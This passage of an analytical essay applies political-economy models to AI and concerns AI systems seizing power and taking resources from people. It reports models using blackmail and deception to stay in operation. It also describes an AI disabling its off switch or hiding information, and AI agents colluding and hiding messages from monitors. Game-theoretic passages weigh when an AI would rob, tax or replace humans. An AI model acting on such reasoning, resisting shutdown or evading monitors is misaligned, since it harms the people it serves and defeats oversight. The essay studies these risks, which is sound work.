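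The campaign raised the share of people who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. It also raised the share who attended a town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government by about 5 percentage points (31 percent), which implies a rise from about 16 to 21 percent. People evidently cared enough to give up something to take part, since Weigel estimated that it cost the average citizen as much as a household earned in a day, and that people in the taxed neighbourhoods spent 43 percent more on it than people elsewhere.

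Because the neighbourhoods were chosen at random, the campaign almost certainly caused the increase, but it is less clear why. Nearly nine in ten people in the taxed neighbourhoods didn't pay, so many of those who took part may have been reacting to the collectors' visit rather than to a loss of money. Residents also came to believe that the government had more revenue, wasted less of it and had a greater duty to provide public goods. News of an oil discovery might raise some of the same expectations.

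ICTD, a research centre on taxation and development, adds that raising an existing tax may not have the same effect as introducing a first one. It also notes that 75 percent of those at the meetings were men, so the tax did not give everyone the same voice.

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, compared taxes with windfalls, meaning income such as oil revenue that a government gets without taxing its people. She ran her experiments on 1,863 people during a public awareness campaign in Indonesia, varying the kind of revenue and the information people received. The Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?* summarises her finding that people were more motivated to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes. Other researchers later reran the analysis with Paler's data and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked,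 according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Their work checks her calculations but can't show whether people elsewhere would react the same way.

Another experiment, *Accountability and taxation*, separately tested two ways in which taxes differ from windfalls. People earn the money they pay in tax, and they have it in their hands before the government takes it. Taxation made participants demand more accountability when both conditions held. A tax on an AI company's profits would meet neither condition for most citizens. If the government gave everyone an income and then taxed it, people would have held the money but not earned it.

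These experiments show that taxes can make people demand more, but a ruler doesn't have to meet those demands. In Bates and Lien's theory, he listens because people who dislike his policies can move their wealth or pay less willingly. If he doesn't need their money, he can ignore them.

### Replacing workers, officials and soldiers

Even a ruler with a great deal of oil needs people to guard the wells and staff the ministries. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how AI could remove these needs as well. He presents it as an unlikely worst case, in which:

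1. AI and robots learn to do nearly all the work that people do.
2. A country's output, inventions and military power then no longer depend on how many people it has, or on their health and skills.
3. The people who control the machines gain nothing by paying for schools, hospitals or a basic income for everyone else.
4. Machines also help them to detect and suppress protest, so they have less to fear.
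5. They take back the rights and benefits that earlier elites granted to workers.

Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and uses the profits to buy food and hire gardeners, and the state taxes the sales, profits and wages. If the family converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land and ran its house, it would no longer need customers or staff, whereas even a very cruel feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food. The state would also have no sales or wages to tax.

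*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and states will replace people with AI without anyone planning it, because those that don't will fall behind their rivals. Governments serve people partly because people vote and partly because governments rely on them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

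They also see a danger in having the state tax AI and share out the money, the usual remedy proposed for unemployment caused by AI. Suppose a worker pays £10,000 a year in tax. He can join others in threatening to stop working or paying. If a machine takes his job and the government pays him £10,000 a year instead, he has no work or taxes to withhold, and the government can threaten to stop his payments.

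*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, likewise compares a government funded by AI to a rentier state. The money might not reach the government, though. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that robots and data centres stay where they are, so the country that hosts them can tax them. But much of the profit from AI comes from intellectual property, which a foreign company can hold in another country while charging its local branch a fee to use it. In that case, the company could become independent of the host country's people while the government grew poorer.

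Replacing soldiers and officials may matter even more than replacing taxpayers, because soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through 20 officers, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is 12 percent. If machines reduce the number of officers to two, the chance rises to 81 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator now needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that AI loyal to him could replace them.

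That doesn't necessarily make him safe. The same essay warns that insiders could plant secret instructions in an automated army, or attackers could hack and seize it, which might make coups more likely. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that a ruler can also be left with only the appearance of power when AI systems decide what information reaches him and draft his decisions. It cites an automated system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients. The recipients had to prove they didn't owe the money, and ministers were insulated from the harm until a royal commission investigated. Replacing officials with machines can therefore leave a ruler dependent on the people who build and run them, but that does little for everyone else.

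Carvalho is right that a ruler's interest in people's output won't protect them if their work is worth less to him than what he could get from the land and energy they use. But Carvalho's prediction also requires the people in control to care little about everyone else. He expects the rich to lose their sympathy for other people as they stop dealing with them, which is possible but much more speculative than his argument about work.

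### Rules that an AI company writes for itself

If AI makes a company very powerful, the company faces the same problem as a king who wants people to believe his promises. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Hall, 2026) makes this case about Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. In January 2026, Anthropic published a revised "constitution" under which Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power.

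Hall praises the document's aims but says it isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can change it at any time. The company could also retrain Claude to approve of whatever the company does. He compares this to the Prussia of Frederick the Great, who held enlightened views but left no institutions to make his successors follow them. Hall thinks OpenAI and Google have the same problem with the rules for their own models.

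As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members. A contract would guarantee the board access to Anthropic's safety tests and internal discussions. A vote of the board or a petition from employees would delay a model's release by 90 days. He argues that such limits could also help the company by attracting researchers who worry about how it will use its power. This resembles North and Weingast's claim that a king could borrow more once his power was limited.

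A more modest arrangement would let outside evaluators examine the company's models and publish reports that the company couldn't veto. Suppose the company would gain 100 by secretly breaking one of its rules, and would lose 300 if customers, employees and regulators found out. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, its expected loss is 60, so it breaks the rule. If evaluators raise the chance to 80 percent, the expected loss is 240, so it keeps the rule.

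But the evaluators don't impose the loss of 300 themselves. If customers couldn't do without the company's AI and regulators couldn't act, the company might lose only 50 if discovered, and it would break the rule even if it was certain to be caught. Evaluators therefore work more like the constitution in Weingast's theory than the outside enforcer Hall wants. The constitution helps people agree that someone has broken a rule, but leaves them to respond. The evaluators' reports would also offer less protection if the company could end their access or choose what they see.

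Hall's comparison with an absolute monarch overstates the difficulty for now. Courts can still enforce a company's contracts, including one with an outside board, whereas no court had authority over Frederick. Hall replies that an AI company might later become too powerful for regulators and competitors to constrain, so it should accept the limits before then. But a contract signed now would help only while the state could enforce it.

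### What subjects could still rely on

People who lose their jobs to AI could live on income from shares in the companies that own it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep many people prosperous. A ruler could also tax the shares, so he might protect them for the same reason he protects a farmer's ox. But a shareholder is useful to him only while companies need investors' money. If AI companies can pay for growth out of profits, he could seize the shares without losing much future output.

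Who owns the shares also matters. In McGuire and Olson's model, a majority that earns a smaller share of the country's income chooses a higher tax, so concentrated ownership would give owners more reason to fear democracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that if most income went to the owners of capital and land, others would find it increasingly hard to catch up by working.

People in many countries can already vote, which may be the best reason to doubt that AI would affect those countries as oil affected dictatorships. Andersen and Ross report that other studies found oil makes dictatorships less likely to become democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. Ross saw no discernible harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States, even though Norway's fuel exports were worth over 13 percent of its national income in 1995.

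But these democracies still needed their citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, so they show only that voting can survive one new source of income. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI to draft laws and advise them on which to pass.

Rival companies and states could limit one another's power. Carvalho considers a future in which AI is cheap enough for every country to build and run its own, so no company can threaten to cut a country off. He thinks this would reduce the danger but not remove it, because companies that sell products built on AI could still become very powerful. Competition also wouldn't give anyone a new reason to need workers. A farmer can escape a harsh lord only if another lord has a use for him. Competition between states may also push them to replace people faster.

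Subjects might also use AI to organise, for example to understand a complicated law, find others with the same complaint or plan a protest. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI could weaken authoritarian states, because it would leave them with many unemployed and resentful citizens and would lack the loyalty and willingness to sacrifice that such states rely on. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, too, people without work have less to lose by revolting.

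Rulers can use the same technology, though. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduced unrest. Better organisation also can't make a strike effective if nobody needs the strikers' work, so people would have to use their organisation to win elections, defend their property or threaten a revolt.

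Much may therefore depend on what people secure while rulers still need them. *Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their reasons to look after their citizens. By Buchanan's reasoning, such a tax would last only while the people it protected kept enough power to defend it. They would be better able to defend it if the revenue had already bought them shares, or paid for courts and parties that could act on their behalf, than if it had paid only for a monthly allowance.

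## Applying the theory to a superintelligent AI

An AI that can replace a ruler's soldiers and officials might also replace the ruler. Thompson asks how it would then treat people if it wanted resources and gave no weight to their welfare. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible starts turning the whole Earth into paperclips. In Thompson's version, the AI wants zinc that people own and can either buy it or steal it.

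Whatever an AI's final goal, acquiring resources efficiently helps it achieve more of that goal. Thompson therefore expects even this AI to refrain from robbing people when it would lose more than it gained. He considers four cases, each with people in a weaker position than in the one before.

### Thompson's four cases

At first people can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it or cutting off its electricity, computing power or internet access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI gains 10 by buying the zinc and 100 by stealing it, but ends up losing 50 overall if people punish the theft. People lose 60 if they do nothing about the theft, and 40 if they take the zinc back and punish the AI. They would punish a theft, so the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 80 by punishing it, they would do nothing, so the AI steals. A harsher penalty wouldn't deter the AI, because it can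 predict that nobody will impose it.

In the second case the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals. Each AI can rob people only in its own territory. If one takes everything, people move to a rival that takes less, so it may do better by skimming, taking little enough that they stay. In the third case people have nowhere to go, but the AI still loses future income if it leaves them no reason to produce. Like Olson's stationary bandit, it has an encompassing interest in their output and may prefer to tax them.

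In both cases, the AI holds back under the same condition as the human ruler who chose between seizure and restraint. With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.74. Thompson thinks a superintelligent AI would easily meet this threshold, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He adds that it might even bind itself to a fixed tax if people would then produce more.

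In the last case the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because other AIs may get to the zinc first. People respond as Leeson's African villagers did, by producing only what they need for themselves and making goods to sell only after they have been paid. The AI pays in advance if it is patient enough to value the later delivery of those goods more than what it could earn by ignoring people.

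| What protects people | How the AI ranks its options, best first | It holds back if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | steal unpunished; trade; steal and suffer punishment | punishing costs people less than the theft | it steals, and nobody punishes it |
| Flight to a rival | steal; skim; rob those who remain; trade | δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s) | it steals, and people flee |
| The AI's future income | steal; tax; rob people who now produce little; trade | δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s) | it steals every year |
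| Goods that don't exist yet | rob full stores; trade; ignore people; rob bare stores | δ ≥ I/E | it ignores people, who live at subsistence |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and it is impatient.

The AI ranks trade differently in the last two cases, and the result of the last one depends on this. The AI would rather rob people who produce little than trade with them when it has an encompassing interest, but it would rather trade when it buys on credit. If it valued trade as little in the credit case as in the previous one, it would never pay in advance, and people would stay at subsistence.

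The conclusion also depends on how people and AIs behave outside the models. Thompson assumes that humanity acts as one, that rival AIs don't collude, that nobody can force people to produce, and that what people produce stays worth having.

### Humanity as a single player

In the first case, humanity loses 40 if it punishes the AI and 60 if it lets the theft pass. Suppose ten countries share the loss from the theft equally. A country that punishes the AI by itself loses 40 to avoid losing 6, so each waits for the others. The AI could also divide the countries by giving some of them a share of the zinc, as the ruler does in Weingast's game.

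Withholding is harder still. A village chief could perhaps stop his people from keeping a surplus that would attract robbers, but nobody can stop eight billion people from keeping one.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the same simplification, treating humanity as one player and AIs as another. They point out that this may be realistic for the AIs, because millions of copies of one system could share the same goals and act together. Unlike a human ruler, an AI served by its own copies might not have to worry that its captains will desert it, in which case people would have a coordination problem that their ruler didn't.

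### Rivals that collude

People can flee only if another AI will take them in on better terms. Suppose two AIs each collect 30 a year from people while they compete. If they agree to turn away each other's runaways, each can collect 50. An AI that breaks the agreement attracts everyone and collects 80 for one year, then both go back to 30. If each AI values next year's income at δ times this year's, keeping the agreement is worth 50/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 80 + 30δ/(1 − δ), so they keep it if δ is at least 0.6.

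The patience that Thompson relies on therefore also makes collusion easier. An AI patient enough to skim instead of steal (one with a discount factor of 0.74 or more) is also patient enough to collude. Thompson accepts that collusion would take away people's ability to exit, leaving them to depend on the AI's encompassing interest.

There is already some evidence that AI agents collude. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which agents built on language models divided up markets or reduced competition without being told to. Such agents can also hide messages to one another in prices or product descriptions, where ordinary monitoring would miss them.

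*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more hopeful account of a world with several superintelligent AIs. As a paperclip-making AI uses up more of the world, further paperclips become less valuable to it, while other agents gain more by stopping it. Eventually their combined interest in stopping it outweighs its interest in continuing. This is a good reason to doubt that one AI could take everything unopposed. But the other AIs would be protecting what they want for themselves, so they might stop the first AI from seizing a mine and then seize it themselves.

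### Forced work

Thompson considers the possibility that an AI would enslave people, and treats it as another form of encompassing interest. A patient slave-owner gives his slaves food, healthcare and education if this raises what he can take from them over time. Thompson thinks this would protect people against gratuitous cruelty, though it wouldn't prevent profitable cruelty, like the hostage-taking in King Leopold's Congo.

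The cost of supervision used to give rulers a reason to leave people some freedom. In the earlier estate example, the ruler preferred a fixed quota of 25 because supervision left him only 15 after the overseer's cost of 15 per worker. If an AI ruler can watch each worker for 1, it receives 29 by supervising and has no reason to switch to a quota. An able worker then keeps 30 instead of 55 under the quota.

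Withholding also fails if the AI can do the work itself. Leeson's traders needed villagers to gather the rubber, but an AI that wants zinc may be able to take the mine and dig out the ore.

### When an AI can replace people

An AI may also find a cheaper source of zinc than human labour. The following example isn't Thompson's, and its numbers are invented. The AI can still tax people for 30 a year, or rob them for 100 now and 5 a year afterwards. But it can also pay 200 once to build machines, seize the 100, and earn 40 a year from then on without any people. The three courses are worth:

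- taxing: 30/(1 − δ)
- robbing: 100 + 5δ/(1 − δ)
- replacing: 100 − 200 + 40δ/(1 − δ)

| Discount factor | Taxing | Robbing | Replacing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 112 | −7 | robs people |
| 0.80 | 150 | 120 | 60 | taxes them |
| 0.90 | 300 | 145 | 260 | taxes them |
| 0.95 | 600 | 195 | 660 | replaces them |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 | 3,860 | replaces them |

Taxing still beats robbing if δ is at least 0.74, but it beats replacing only if δ is at most 130/140, or about 0.93. The AI restrains itself only between these two values. A very patient AI gets rid of people here because it has so long to benefit from the machines, whereas Thompson expects the AI's long life to make it safer.

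The range of discount factors at which the AI taxes people narrows as the machines get cheaper. If the machines cost 500, the range is 0.74 to 0.98. If they cost less than 98, the AI doesn't tax people at any discount factor.

The machines needn't be as productive as people for the AI to prefer them. If people produce 100 a year and pay 30 in tax, the AI gets more from machines that produce 40, because it keeps everything they make. People could respond by paying more. At a discount factor of 0.95, a tax of 33 would be enough to save them, and a tax of 40 would be enough however patient the AI was. But as the machines improve, the tax needed rises, and eventually people can't pay it and still feed themselves.

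The AI also has to want something that people are using, such as their land. If it could put the machines in an empty desert, it could collect 40 from the machines and still collect 30 in taxes from people.

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that does become powerful will rob people. In the example, he is right at low discount factors, but at high ones a more patient AI is more dangerous. A short-sighted AI may also be less likely to become powerful, since gaining power usually means giving something up now for benefits later.

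If an AI needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting, Thompson suggests that people bribe it to stop. He argues that they would be willing to offer more if the harm were greater. They would still need to have something that the AI wanted and couldn't simply take.

### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage gives Thompson a reason to expect that even a vastly superior AI would want people's work. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if he gives up less than others do by performing it, even if he is worse at it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. An accountant needs an hour but charges $300, so she hires the accountant.

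In the same way, an AI that could be designing tiny machines or spacecraft may prefer to leave zinc to people. Salib and Goldstein add that the better an AI becomes at its most valuable work, the more it gives up by doing anything else. Its gains from trading with people could therefore grow as it becomes more capable.

The theory explains why people might still have work, but not why the work would pay enough to live on. An AI isn't short of time in the way the lawyer is, because it can copy itself, but its copies need chips and energy. Suppose repairing a rack of computers takes a worker one day, and she needs 5 units of energy a day to live:

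| What the AI is short of | What the repair would cost the AI if it did the work itself | Most it will pay her | Can she live on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1 unit of energy | 1 | no |
| Chips | chip time worth 20 units of energy to it | 20 | yes |

Salib and Goldstein accept this objection. They write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope a very capable AI would solve the shortage, for instance by inventing fusion power, and then be short of chips, which people don't need to live. But an AI that can build fusion plants can probably build chip factories too, and running more chips takes more energy.

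The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that neither side can seize the other's property. The lawyer hires the accountant partly because she can't take the accountant's house and rent it out. An AI that can seize land might gain more from the land than from trading with the people who live on it.

### Before an AI is too strong to punish

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) studies an earlier stage, when people design an AI and can still try to correct it. It compares the AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, to an employment contract, because neither can cover every situation. If a worker is carrying boxes across a room and a vase stands in her way, she will walk around it even if her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that if she breaks it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot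 whose reward depends only on moving boxes will knock the vase over.

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, whoever has control rights decides what happens. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is the ability to enforce the decision. A company may have the right to switch off its AI, but the AI has real authority if it can disable the switch or hide anything that would lead the company to use it. In Thompson's first case, people need real authority, and they could lose it even while every law and contract still gave them formal authority.

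Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI's reluctance to ask for human decisions might be a warning sign of bad aims, because human intervention hinders an AI more if its aims differ from ours. They also note that an AI could hide this reluctance by asking often about things that hardly matter to it.

An AI that wants more power may have trouble controlling its own helpers. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) considers a paperclip-making AI that starts with no power to take anything. The paper assumes that the AI can gain this power only by switching on a second AI that specialises in accumulating power and wants nothing else. Suppose the first AI has 10 tonnes of metal and the second could seize a million. The second would be stronger, so it would keep the million tonnes and take the 10 as well. The first AI foresees this and never switches the second one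 on.

This is a clever use of the ruler's dilemma, but it depends heavily on the assumption about helpers. An AI that can improve itself directly doesn't need a helper. It could also make a copy of itself that shares its goal, and the copy would willingly turn the million tonnes into paperclips. Thompson sets the problem aside by assuming that his AI can control any helpers it creates. Even if Gans is right about why an AI might not seek power, he hasn't explained why an AI that already has power would hold back.

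### Giving AIs legal rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that people would be safer if AIs could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. They begin with a game in which humans and AIs each decide whether to attack. Humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

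Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would get if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes people and AIs towards this outcome. The law lets an AI's owner delete or retrain it at any time, so an AI with goals of its own has little to lose by fighting.

A right not to be deleted might not change this. Suppose humans make the AIs work for them and give them x of the 5,000, keeping the rest. The AIs obey if x is more than 1,000. Humans prefer this to leaving the AIs alone if humans keep more than 3,000, so any x between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. But if the total is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no x meets both.

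Contracts do better because both sides gain from them. For example, an AI could sell people a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade brings each side a payoff of 3, after 1,667 trades each has gained more than 5,000, the most that either could get by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the parties are patient enough. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, that is a yearly discount factor of about 0.80, which is not very demanding. If they trade once a year, hardly anyone is patient enough. The 5,000 also has to include the value of everything an AI could ever do with a planet to itself, so it may be much too low.

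Even when trade is worth more than war, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side. A side should then keep the peace only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help by showing them that people intend to cooperate, much as a constitution helps subjects coordinate in Weingast's theory.

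The evidence cited for the peaceful effects of trade comes from human groups. In a randomised trial, for instance, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the general idea but provides little evidence about a party that could easily win a war.

Peace may also leave humans with very little. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so they should be able to agree on a division that gives both more. If the AI instead has a 95 percent chance of winning, it can expect 76 percent from war and humans can expect 4 percent. Both still prefer peace, but humans might get barely more than 4 percent. As in Buchanan's contract between unequals, the weaker side's share depends on how much harm it could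 do.

Rights could also help an AI become stronger, since it could spend what it earns on weapons or research. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight, and would deny them the right to privacy and the right to copy themselves. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, they would set the penalty according to how much it helped the AI gain power.

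They don't expect rights to restrain an AI that could easily defeat people and had no use for human work. Thompson's strongest AI could also defeat people easily, but he assumes it still wants what they produce. Their disagreement with Thompson about such an AI is therefore largely about whether people would still be useful to it.

### Law or shared values

The economist Robin Hanson would rely on law even when AIs are vastly more capable than people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that people have learned to live in peace with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties, without having to share their values. He has compared a future among superior AIs to retiring abroad. A retiree has little to offer an employer, so she mainly needs a country that respects her property, and her neighbours' values matter much less.

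Hanson hopes that AIs will need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same law will protect people. This would help people who can no longer do useful work, whom Thompson's mechanisms mostly would not help. But by Weingast's reasoning, AIs would defend human property only if they feared that their own would be next. They may not fear this, because a rule could fully protect AIs' property while letting them rob humans, much as the settlement of 1688 left out Catholics.

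*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that an AI that wanted what you want would be far better for you than one that only traded with you. It would keep helping you when you had nothing left to trade.

It is difficult to give an AI such aims. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the AI skilfully avoided the obstacles but ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. It had learned the skills the game required but not the intended goal. Pierucci and colleagues would therefore add outside rules, monitoring and penalties so that good behaviour serves the AI's aims, whatever they turn out to be. This is again the first of Thompson's cases, and it works only while somebody can detect violations and impose the penalties.

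Incentives can reduce how much an AI needs to care about people in order to treat them well. Suppose the AI that could replace people with machines collects 30 a year from them in tax, and they keep 70, all of which they would lose if replaced. If the AI values their welfare at a fraction w of its own gains, taxing them is worth 30 + 70w a year to it. However patient it is, it won't replace them with machines that earn 40 as long as w is at least 1/7. This fairly weak concern is enough because taxes already bring in 30 of the 40 that the machines would earn. If the machines earned 400 a year, a very patient AI would have to value people's welfare more than five times as highly as its own gains to keep them.

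Experiments suggest that present training methods don't reliably make AIs unwilling to coerce people. Pierucci and colleagues report on simulations that tested whether AI models would turn against the organisation they worked for. Models including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often used blackmail or deception when it helped them reach a goal or stay in operation, even while acknowledging that it broke the rules. Newer models have replaced these, and the simulations didn't test whether the prospect of future income would restrain a model. A closer test of Thompson's theory would let one agent seize what weaker agents produce, and vary how long they interact, whether the weaker agents can leave, and how easily the strong one can replace them.
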